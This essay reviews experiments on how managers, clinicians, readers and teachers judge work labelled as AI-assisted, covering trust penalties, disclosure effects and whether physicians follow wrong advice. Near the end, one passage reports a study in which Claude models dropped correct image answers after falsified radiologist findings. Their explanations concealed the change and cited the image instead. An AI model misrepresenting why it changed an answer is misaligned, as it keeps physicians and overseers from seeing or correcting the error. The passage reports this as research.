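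Both groups of managers had the same reason to pick the better performer. Whether or not daily users did better at the task on average than non-users, at least one group must have been relying more on its own habits than on any real connection between AI use and performance. Managers lost money if they misjudged this, which makes the result harder to dismiss as careless survey answers.

In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks. The researchers asked 1,006 people to judge how well candidates would suit either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think that candidates who used it were lazy, and this lowered their ratings of those candidates, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, participants thought AI users were slightly better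 suited than people who used ordinary office software.

Participants seem to have taken AI use as a sign of both how lazy a person is and how well equipped they are for the job. AI doesn't help with handwriting, so only the suspicion of laziness remains for that task. Reif also points out that participants were giving first impressions of strangers. A manager who has watched someone work hard for years may think differently.

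### Clinicians rating a colleague

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, most of them physicians. Each read about a physician who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug. The researchers randomly varied whether the physician used no generative AI, used it to verify a decision, or used it as the primary tool for making one.

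| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as primary tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the primary tool lowered the rating of clinical skill by about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect of disclosure in the dismissal notice experiment. Using it to verify a decision lowered the rating by about 0.6 standard deviations. Still, the clinicians rated AI's usefulness for making assessments accurate at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customized for their own institution at 4.96.

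The physician who used AI only to verify a decision had first reached it unaided, just like the physician who used no AI, and then took an extra precaution. The clinicians still gave that physician a penalty of 0.94 points, or 44% of the penalty for using AI as the primary tool. If they had marked AI users down only for contributing less, the penalty for verifying should have been little or nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that people often see asking for advice as a sign of weakness, even when the advice improves the decision. The clinicians may have wondered why a skilled physician would need to check.

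The clinicians who completed the survey may not be typical, because they volunteered after the researchers sent an invitation to a mailing list of about 4,000, and another 123 people started it but didn't finish. The survey ran in August and September 2024, and both the tools and clinicians' habits have changed since.

Members of the public showed a milder version of the same reaction. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Some mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Even mentioning administrative use lowered ratings of the doctor's competence from 3.85 to 3.71 on a 5-point scale, and of trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.66. Using AI for paperwork does not reduce a doctor's contribution to the medical care. But the other advertisements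 did not mention any technology, so people may have been reacting to a doctor advertising any software for handling records, either because it seemed odd or because they worried about their data.

### Managers who could lose money by trusting

In November 2026, news outlets reported on six studies of how managers treat employees who use AI. Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Roman Briker of WHU, a German business school, published the studies in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew on the science site Hayadan, reports that five of the studies were games with real money and the sixth was a field study in which academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

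*Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the main game. The researchers had people write a social media post promoting a research platform and report how many minutes they had spent on it. Detection software classified each post as the worker's own, generated by AI or plagiarized. The researchers then told managers a post's classification, without showing them the post, and asked them to either rely on the worker's time report or pay to check it. A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, and one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing. A manager who paid to check the report was left with $1.00.

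In the first study, 392 full-time managers played this game. They had a 68% chance of relying on a worker who had written the post personally, 24% if AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had plagiarized it. The gap between personally written and AI-generated posts remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was.

The managers' beliefs about the two groups may have differed less than their behaviour towards them. If checking always pays $1.00, relying on a report pays better only when the chance that it is honest exceeds 1.00 ÷ 1.50, or two-thirds. A hypothetical manager might put that chance at 70% for people who wrote their own posts and 60% for people who used AI. If she cared only about the money, she would rely on every report from the first group and none from the second.

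The managers' suspicion could also be reasonable, since someone who generated a post in two minutes has more room to exaggerate their time than someone who spent half an hour writing one. The game measured whether managers believed a report about working time, not whether they thought the post was good. The managers also learned about the AI from detection software, so the workers were closer to being exposed than to disclosing their AI use.

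The researchers found that the loss of trust persisted when managers used AI themselves, when company policy merely permitted AI, and regardless of how important the task was. The loss shrank until it was no longer statistically significant only when the company explicitly encouraged AI use. Encouragement may not have removed it altogether, since a study can easily miss a small effect. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, says that workers lose trust even where employers encourage AI, which contradicts both Dolan and Blizovsky.

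Managers' own AI use made no difference here, although it had in the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, possibly because the questions were different. Managers who use AI know that it can improve performance, which is a reason to hire someone who uses it. But they also know how quickly it can generate a post, so they may doubt someone who claims to have spent half an hour on one.

### Prejudice or a fair inference

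These penalties might come from prejudice against AI or from a reasonable guess that the worker contributed less. An analyst who drafts a report with AI probably did put in less work than one who writes every word, so it is fair to give that analyst less credit for effort, or to expect less of them when the AI is unavailable. It is much less reasonable to expect their next report to be worse if they will still have the AI.

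Some of the results fit the idea that people penalize workers who use AI because they guess that those workers contributed less. Clinicians penalized a physician less for verifying a decision with AI than for relying on AI to make it. A general dislike of AI would not explain why the penalty disappeared for digital tasks in Reif's experiment, or why it shrank so much when companies encouraged AI use, since a post is just as AI-generated when the boss has asked for AI. But the physician who verified a decision with AI and the doctor who automated paperwork still lost some respect, though neither had obviously contributed less to anything that mattered.

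Using Antoniou's model, researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether the penalty shrinks as evaluators get better evidence of quality. The test requires evaluators who know how good the worker's output is, have a financial reason to care only about its quality, and can see how much AI the worker used.

In the closest study, *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Almog later rehired some of them to rate other returning workers. These evaluators saw each worker's accuracy in the first job and how often that worker had switched to the AI's answer. They were more likely to be paired with workers they rated highly, and their pay depended on their partner's accuracy in a second job, again with AI help.

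These evaluators still held AI use against workers. On average, adopting three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than giving one wrong answer did. This is hard to see as a fair deduction for contributing less, because the evaluators' pay depended on the final answers, whoever had thought of them. They may have believed that workers who relied on the AI had been lucky or would use it badly next time. That would be a prediction about accuracy rather than simple dislike, and ruling it out would require showing evaluators a much longer record.

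| Experiment | What evaluators knew | Paid for judging well? | Effect of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal notice | The text of the notice | No | Trust fell by 0.46 standard deviations |
| Hiring for a visual task | How often candidates used AI | Yes | Depended on the manager's own AI use |
| Diabetes care | A description of the physician's decision | No | Skill rating fell by 0.94 or 2.14 points |
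| Time reports | How software classified the post | Yes | Managers' reliance fell from 68% to 24% |
| Categorizing images | Accuracy and use of AI recommendations | Yes | Three more recommendations cost slightly more than one error |

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that reviewers rated engineers' competence 9% lower when they believed the engineers had used AI, even though the code was identical. The code itself therefore can't explain the lower ratings, but a reviewer can still reasonably conclude that an engineer who had help is less skilled than one who wrote the same code alone.

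None of these experiments measured whether a reviewer finds errors. The managers in the time-report game never saw the posts, nobody asked the clinicians to look for mistakes, and Almog gave evaluators the accuracy scores.

Almog's main experiment measured how the prospect of a penalty affects the work. Before the 450 freelancers started, Almog told some of them that the specialist who would help decide whether to rehire them would see only their accuracy, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist had been instructed to judge how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI.

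Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those whose use was private. The visible group spent about 10% longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to follow the AI. Their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% in the private group, or about one extra mistake in every 37 images. For a third group, Almog assured the specialist that every candidate had a strong record and told the workers so, but they still held back from using the AI.

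Almog also asked the workers which quality they wanted the company to praise in public feedback on their profiles: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show how much they had used AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about appearing not to trust their own judgment than about looking lazy. The clinicians may have thought something similar about the physician who checked a decision with AI.

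## Stories, music and news articles labelled as made with AI

People read a briefing on flood insurance for the information, and few care who wrote it as long as it is right. But readers may value a poem partly as one person's expression, so someone who likes a poem less after learning that AI wrote it may be getting less of what they wanted.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, each participant read and rated a short poem or story that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers. That is about a quarter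 of a standard deviation (d = 0.24), and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

An effect this small is easy to miss. The earlier paper *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported no meaningful effect on ratings of creative or descriptive writing. Todasco and Cesare's experiment split 254 readers between three versions, so it would also fail to detect a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time.

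In most of their experiments, Raj and colleagues tried to change the size of the penalty. They compared poetry with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and sad pieces with happy ones. They also had some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. Nothing they tried had a reliable effect. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the follow-up. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger once, but made no detectable difference in two repeats.

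Presenting the work as a collaboration did not help either. Two of the experiments compared three descriptions of the author. The second of the two used five prize-winning stories by humans, to check that people weren't just reacting to ChatGPT's prose.

| Average appeal of | "Written by a person" | "Written by AI" | "Written by a person using AI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's stories (665 readers) | 5.76 | 5.44 | 5.32 |
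| Prize-winning human stories (1,572 readers) | 4.94 | 4.58 | 4.64 |

The difference between the two AI descriptions was not statistically significant in either experiment. A writer who admits to using AI as a tool is apparently marked down about as much as one who has AI do all the work.

### What authenticity can explain

The researchers explain the drop in appeal by arguing that an AI label makes writing seem less authentic, meaning less like somebody's genuine expression. They tested this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the label's effect on appeal could come through its effect on authenticity. In the experiment with 665 readers, the AI label lowered authenticity ratings by 0.53 points. Among readers who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.64 extra points of appeal. Multiplying the two gives 0.34 points, enough to account for the whole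 0.33-point drop in appeal. In the pooled results, authenticity accounts for 0.292 of a total drop of 0.327, and the rest could easily be chance.

These figures fit the explanation but can't establish it. As in the dismissal notice experiment, the researchers varied only the label, so readers may have called a story inauthentic because they already liked it less. In the same experiment, how much readers liked the author and how intelligent they thought the author was could each account for the drop about as well as authenticity could.

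In several of the team's experiments, beliefs about the author's mental abilities statistically accounted for the penalty. Yet the penalty stayed when the researchers improved people's opinion of AI's abilities by having them read the articles. Perhaps the articles did not improve that opinion enough. But those beliefs may never have been the cause, and the same could be true of authenticity. A stronger test would change how authentic a story seems without mentioning AI, for instance by telling some readers that a ghostwriter who had never lost anyone wrote a first-person account of grief.

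Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity to the other explanations because it accounted for the penalty in all eight experiments that measured it. That is a reasonable but fairly weak reason, since the explanations are so closely related.

### The same music by Hans Zimmer or a student

*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment on whether fame protects an artist from the penalty. Carnevale and two colleagues played participants a short piece of music, supposedly from a forthcoming video game. They attributed it either to the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student, and told some participants that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

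Disclosing the use of AI damaged both composers' reputations. Fame helped Zimmer only in that listeners assumed he had relied less on the AI. The researchers had not said how much the AI had done, so listeners had to guess, and they could reasonably guess that an experienced composer had needed less help.

The damage to Zimmer's reputation is harder to defend as an inference about skill. A student who used AI has given listeners little evidence of being able to compose, but Zimmer has decades of film scores, so one AI-assisted piece should hardly change anyone's estimate of his ability. Listeners may instead have thought that using AI was beneath him, which is closer to Schilke and Reimann's idea of breaking an unwritten rule. The experiment found a disclosure penalty, but it measured opinions of the composer, not the music, so it doesn't show whether people thought the piece itself sounded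 worse.

In a second experiment, participants judged an advertising employee who was known for creativity. Saying that AI had helped with the creative work harmed the employee's reputation, and saying that it had helped only with administrative tasks harmed it less, according to FIU News' *AI may boost productivity* (2026). An employee who made a point of avoiding AI did no better than one who never mentioned it. People who don't use AI therefore have little reason to say so, which makes a missing label hard to interpret.

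### News readers and the meaning of "AI-generated"

How people judge news also depends on what they imagine the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran their first experiment in 2023 with nearly 2,000 Americans. Each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate each one was or how willing they were to share it. People had written half the headlines and ChatGPT the other half.

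An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label. The AI label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, regardless of who wrote them. It therefore seems to have made readers more reluctant to believe headlines without helping them tell true from false. However, as in the experiment with labelled pictures, the study was designed so that a headline's origin did not indicate whether it was true.

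In the second experiment, some participants also read a definition of the label. The label still lowered ratings if they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no definition. It did not lower ratings if they read that AI had only improved the style, or even that it had written the first draft. Readers in 2023 apparently took an unexplained label to mean that no human had been involved. They may assume something else now that AI is a more ordinary writing tool.

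This looks inconsistent with the results for fiction, where human involvement did not help. One explanation is that readers mainly want a headline to be accurate, and a human editor can correct an AI's draft, whereas readers who want a novelist's own voice lose some of it whenever AI writes a sentence. Another is that Altay and Gilardi said exactly what the AI had done, while readers of fiction were told only that "a person using AI" wrote the story and may have assumed that AI did most of the writing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found some support for both explanations in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* Disclosing that AI had drafted a piece lowered its ratings much more than disclosing that AI had edited it. Disclosing AI editing lowered ratings slightly for stories but made little difference for argumentative essays.

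Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same complete, human-written news article about health, with or without a vague line saying that AI tools had assisted. Participants rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and how likely they were to share it. The line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale (p = 0.021), and the penalty did not detectably depend on the supposed author's race or gender.

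Cheong and colleagues also collected 2,520 ratings of the article from two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rated it 0.11 and 0.13 points lower when it disclosed AI help. Each model rated the same article 1,260 times, so the ratings are evidence about only two raters. Without disclosure, GPT-4o-mini gave higher ratings to Black authors than to Asian ones, and Qwen gave higher ratings to women than to men. These differences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help. Newer models may behave differently, but publishers who use AI to screen submissions can't assume it will ignore the label, and neither can anyone who uses AI to review scientific papers.

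### When a lower rating is a mistake

Suppose a widow learns that AI wrote a friend's letter of condolence, and she thinks less of the letter though not a word has changed. Her reaction is reasonable, because she wanted to know that her friend had sat down and thought about her. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), which draws on 990 evaluations, disclosure lowered readers' opinions most for social and interpersonal writing, where this kind of reason is strongest.

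Now suppose she finds the instructions on a medicine bottle less clear after learning that AI wrote them. Here she is wrong, because the instructions are as clear as they were before. Whether the discount is an error depends on what the person was judging. The size of the discount can't show this, because it may be the same in both cases.

| What people rated | Work | Is a drop for identical work a mistake? |
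| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment and appeal | Poems and stories | Not if they value a person's expression |
| Creativity | Poems and stories | Depends whether they mean the text or its author |
| Credit and reputation | Music | Not if it matches how much the AI did |
| Writing quality and comprehensiveness | News article | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | News article | Depends how often such articles are wrong |
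| Accuracy | Headlines | Yes in the experiment; elsewhere it depends on real error rates |
| Willingness to share | News article and headlines | Depends on their reason for sharing |

Cheong and colleagues combine their four ratings into one score, which mixes outcomes from three rows of the table. Readers who can't check a headline can reasonably judge it by its origin, so the lower accuracy ratings were a mistake only because the AI headlines in the experiment were just as likely to be true.

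Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge a piece of fiction for its artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. If readers only minded losing a human voice, the second group should have penalized the AI label less, but the penalty was about the same in both groups. This suggests that some of the penalty comes from misjudging the text. The evidence is limited, though, because both groups rated the piece on the same scale of general appeal, so feelings about the author could still have affected the second group's ratings.

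People's behaviour also casts some doubt on how much they value human authorship. Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to read the rest. An AI label lowered their ratings of the story. It did not change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they offered, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Raj and colleagues likewise found that the label had no effect when readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. Ten cents is a weak test, and people who have started a story may just want to know how it ends. But readers who rate a story lower and still offer as much for it may be expressing a principle more than reporting a worse experience.

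In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, readers rated AI stories higher than human ones, so for those stories the penalty cannot be defended as a fair guess that AI fiction is worse. The researchers gave 1,682 people stories by humans and by AI, with labels that were sometimes false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Stories that people believed were written by humans still got better ratings, whatever their real origin, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the 16 experiments did not test whether AI fiction is usually worse, because they never compared AI writing with human writing.

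A label can also lower people's opinion of a text without weakening its effect on them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI had written the arguments did not detectably change that effect.

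### What a 6% drop does to a ranking

A 6% drop in score matters little to a reader choosing a bedtime story, but it matters more when someone has to use a cutoff. A magazine that accepted every story scoring above 5.5 would have accepted the average ChatGPT story in the first row of the earlier table under a human byline (5.76) and rejected it under an AI one (5.44).

The label does more damage in more selective competitions. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and the label lowers them by 0.24 standard deviations. If a contest accepts the top half of human-labelled stories, it accepts 41% of equally good AI-labelled ones. If it accepts the top 10%, only 6.4% of the AI-labelled stories get in, and if it accepts the top 1%, about 0.5% do, which is half the rate for human-labelled stories. The label would not affect the ranking if every entry carried it, so the loss falls on those who disclose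 while others keep quiet. That loss is reasonable in a prize for human storytelling, but unfair when a publisher is choosing the clearest explanation of a tax form.

Adding more judges would make this worse. Averaging a panel's scores partly cancels out differences in taste, which cause much of the variation in scores, but it doesn't cancel out a discount that all the judges share. Suppose the stories' real merits vary with a standard deviation of half a point (an invented figure). Then 6.4% of the AI-labelled stories would still meet the cutoff for the top 10% with a single judge, but only about 3.7% would with the average of ten judges.

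## Radiologists given the same advice under different labels

Some readers rated an AI story lower and then offered just as much to finish it. This is hard to interpret because there is no correct amount to like a story. A chest X-ray is a better test because the patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't. Researchers can therefore record both what a physician thinks of a piece of advice and whether the physician was right to follow it.

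Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recorded both in *Do as AI say* (2021). Their participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant worked through eight real cases online. Each case included an X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice in the form of a list of findings and a diagnosis.

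Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told some physicians that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and told the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both advisers as having a record on a par with experts in the field. Each physician saw only one label, because the researchers worried that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to fit their views about AI.

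Each physician received correct advice on six randomly chosen cases and wrong advice on two, with plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. The physician rated the advice on four seven-point scales, then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and proposed another. This is close to the policy editor's job of deciding whether to pass somebody else's work. The researchers counted the final diagnosis as correct if the physician accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. The scoring was generous, since a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another was still counted as correct.

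### Lower ratings, similar decisions

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they thought a radiologist had written it (0.53, p = 0.001). The other physicians showed no significant difference (0.22, p = 0.165). The label did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy in either group. Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct. It was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other physicians.

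| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating under the human label, compared with the AI label | +0.53 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Rating of wrong advice, compared with correct advice | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Correct advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
| Physicians who followed both wrong pieces | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Physicians who rejected both wrong pieces | 28.3% | 17.3% |

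The acceptance and rejection rates in the table follow from the other published figures and are enough to estimate sensitivity (d′), which was about 1.3 for radiologists and about 0.4 for the other physicians. Both groups leaned towards accepting advice, radiologists slightly more so (C was about 0.65, against 0.50). The radiologists did better because they were better at telling good advice from bad, not because they were stricter.

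The researchers found no significant evidence that the AI label made physicians stricter or more discerning. However, their estimates are imprecise. For radiologists, the 95% confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds of a correct diagnosis under one label compared with the other.

So the radiologists expressed less trust in the AI but followed it about as often as they followed Dr. Johnson. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, the ratings may not have reflected what physicians thought, or physicians may have given answers they considered socially desirable.

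The rating scale suggests another explanation. Two of the four questions were about the adviser: how much the physician trusted CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson, and whether the physician would consult that source again. A radiologist might well prefer a colleague who can answer questions, and so rate CHEST-AI lower, but still agree with it that a patient has a broken rib. The researchers averaged the four answers, so we can't tell from the published ratings how much of the discount was about the advice itself.

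The ratings were a poor guide to how carefully people checked. If the policy editor gives AI-assisted briefings lower marks, her manager can't conclude that she is letting fewer bad ones through.

### Two wrong answers per physician

The researchers used only eight cases because they doubted that enough physicians would finish a longer study. They made most of the advice correct because they expected any system a hospital would use to be mostly correct. They acknowledge that the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians, that no real patient was at risk, and that an online form cannot reproduce a conversation between colleagues.

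Each physician received only two wrong pieces of advice, so the experiment provides little information about individuals. Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who followed both as "susceptible", but chance alone could produce similar figures. If every radiologist had the same independent 50% chance of rejecting each wrong piece, about 25% would follow both and 25% would reject both, which is close to the actual 27.5% and 28.3%. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% and 14%, compared with an actual 41.7% and 17.3%. Some physicians may be reliably gullible, but these figures are only weak evidence of that, and nothing the researchers measured about the physicians significantly predicted who would be misled.

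The experiment also had no group that read the X-rays without advice, so it cannot show how many errors the wrong advice caused. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* includes such a comparison for radiologists looking for lung cancer. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how they saw the result. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, false alarms rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

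Wrong AI advice also misleads experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Neither of these experiments had a group that received the same errors from a human adviser, so they show that physicians follow bad advice from AI, but not that they follow it because it comes from AI. The 2021 experiment suggests that a respected colleague's bad advice would do similar harm.

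Gaube and colleagues think physicians may have fixed on the diagnosis they were given and then looked for features that fitted it. Physicians usually look at a case alone before asking for a second opinion, so the researchers suggest that showing AI advice only on request might help. Physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so some probably had doubts but followed the advice anyway.

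### A follow-up in which all the advice was correct

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues reused the cases and the two labels with 223 physicians, but gave only correct advice. For half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers analysed six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal, with no abnormality to mark, and a technical fault had removed the arrows from another.

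They write in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but their analysis doesn't support this. The difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.771), and they conclude in their discussion that they found no convincing evidence of either algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation.

The label did affect the diagnoses. For advice without arrows, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.10, p = 0.007). Because all the advice was correct, a correct diagnosis just meant agreeing with it, so the higher odds don't necessarily mean the physicians read the X-rays better. A physician who agreed with all eight pieces of advice without opening an X-ray would have had a perfect score.

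Suppose a radiologist rejects 12% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. Under the AI label, she rejects 8% of correct advice, so her score in an experiment like this, which includes no wrong advice, rises from 88% to 92%. She may have become better at recognizing good advice. But if she has only become more willing to agree, with the same d′ as before, she now rejects 41% of wrong advice instead of 50%, and more errors reach her patients. Her score would be the same in either case. The experiment measures only one of the two proportions needed to calculate d′, so it cannot test discernment.

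The researchers left out errors because they wanted to test an ideal adviser and feared that, with so few cases, even a little wrong advice would make physicians dismiss the adviser. They also expected that these physicians would have followed wrong advice, as physicians in the earlier experiment had.

Comparing the two experiments helps explain the radiologists' lower ratings in 2021. For correct advice without arrows, physicians rated the AI at 4.96 in the experiment where some advice was wrong and 5.28 in the one where all of it was correct, while their ratings of the human adviser barely differed (5.28 and 5.26). This fits the explanation Dietvorst's team proposed for algorithm aversion, that people hold a mistake against an algorithm more than against a person. The comparison also adds to that team's studies, because here the AI and the human made the same mistakes. However, the two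 groups of physicians took part two years apart, and opinions of AI may have changed in ways that the researchers' few questions about attitudes missed.

Radiologists in the 2023 experiment were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, although they were not significantly more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may think an AI analyzes the image differently, which would make agreement with it more reassuring than agreement with a colleague.

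### Ratings in other parts of medicine

Lower ratings also appear outside radiology. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, members of the public rated advice labelled as AI's less reliable than advice labelled as a human's (d = 0.28), and they rated advice labelled "human + AI" no higher than advice labelled as AI's alone. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that experts rated AI-generated answers to patients' questions higher when they did not know the source. In the same research, lay people who didn't know the source rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

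Psychiatrists' ratings suggest that an AI label can make reviewers distinguish less between good and bad advice. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) had 83 psychiatrists, more than half of them trainees, review treatment recommendations for an imaginary patient with depression. They told one group that AI had written the recommendations and the other that the patient's own psychiatrist had. The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations but not of incorrect ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The researchers suggest that a wrong recommendation prompts people to think harder and rely less on the label.

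Some of that discount may be fair, because a patient's own psychiatrist has met her and could know things that aren't in the notes. The psychiatrists also only gave ratings, and after the X-ray experiment it would be unwise to assume that their decisions would have shown the same discount.

The mismatch between trust and decisions also appears when no advice is labeled as human. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect AI recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Similarly, clinicians in the survey by Yang and colleagues gave low marks to a colleague who relied on AI, but this does not show that they would reject the AI's advice themselves.

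Distrust of AI does sometimes seem to affect the diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an esophageal condition, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Studies of wrong AI advice have had mixed results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in an experiment, physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. But according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned significantly worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors.

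### Newer experiments that count missed errors

The closest recent match to the 2021 experiment used lay people instead of clinicians. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 46 people in the analysis. Participants looked at X-rays of limbs and quickly agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or other people, described as fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. More than a third of it was wrong.

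People took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. Using a model of these response times, the researchers attributed the delay to caution, meaning that people wanted more evidence before giving either answer. This differs from a stricter threshold for accepting work, because people also wanted more evidence before rejecting it.

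The extra caution made no detectable difference to how often they noticed a fracture that the advice had missed. In the second experiment, people accepted correct advice that a bone was intact slightly less often when it was attributed to AI (88%) than when it was attributed to radiologists (92%). A clinician with several minutes per image might make better use of the same caution.

In another experiment, teachers did worse under the AI label for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers could work out the right mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

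When the mark was too generous, teachers corrected it about equally well under both labels. When it was too harsh, their own marks were an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark if they thought AI rather than a human had given it. This disadvantaged the students whom the AI had marked down. Yet teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both the harsh and the generous versions. They may expect a machine to be strict, and so find a low mark from one more believable, though the experiment did not test this directly.

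AI models that read scans may defer to people in a similar way. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After a model answered, they showed it a false finding, presented as either an image-analysis tool's output or a radiologist's remark. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from the tool, and in 10 of 13 when it came from the radiologist. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, usually deferred to both.

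The label may not be the cause. The tool's finding came as structured data, and only if the model called the tool, whereas the radiologist's remark came as ordinary text in the conversation. The sample is also very small. But the models' written explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding, and they often cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer. A physician who read only the final explanation would have seen no sign that the model had changed its answer.

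## Software engineers reviewing the same code under different labels

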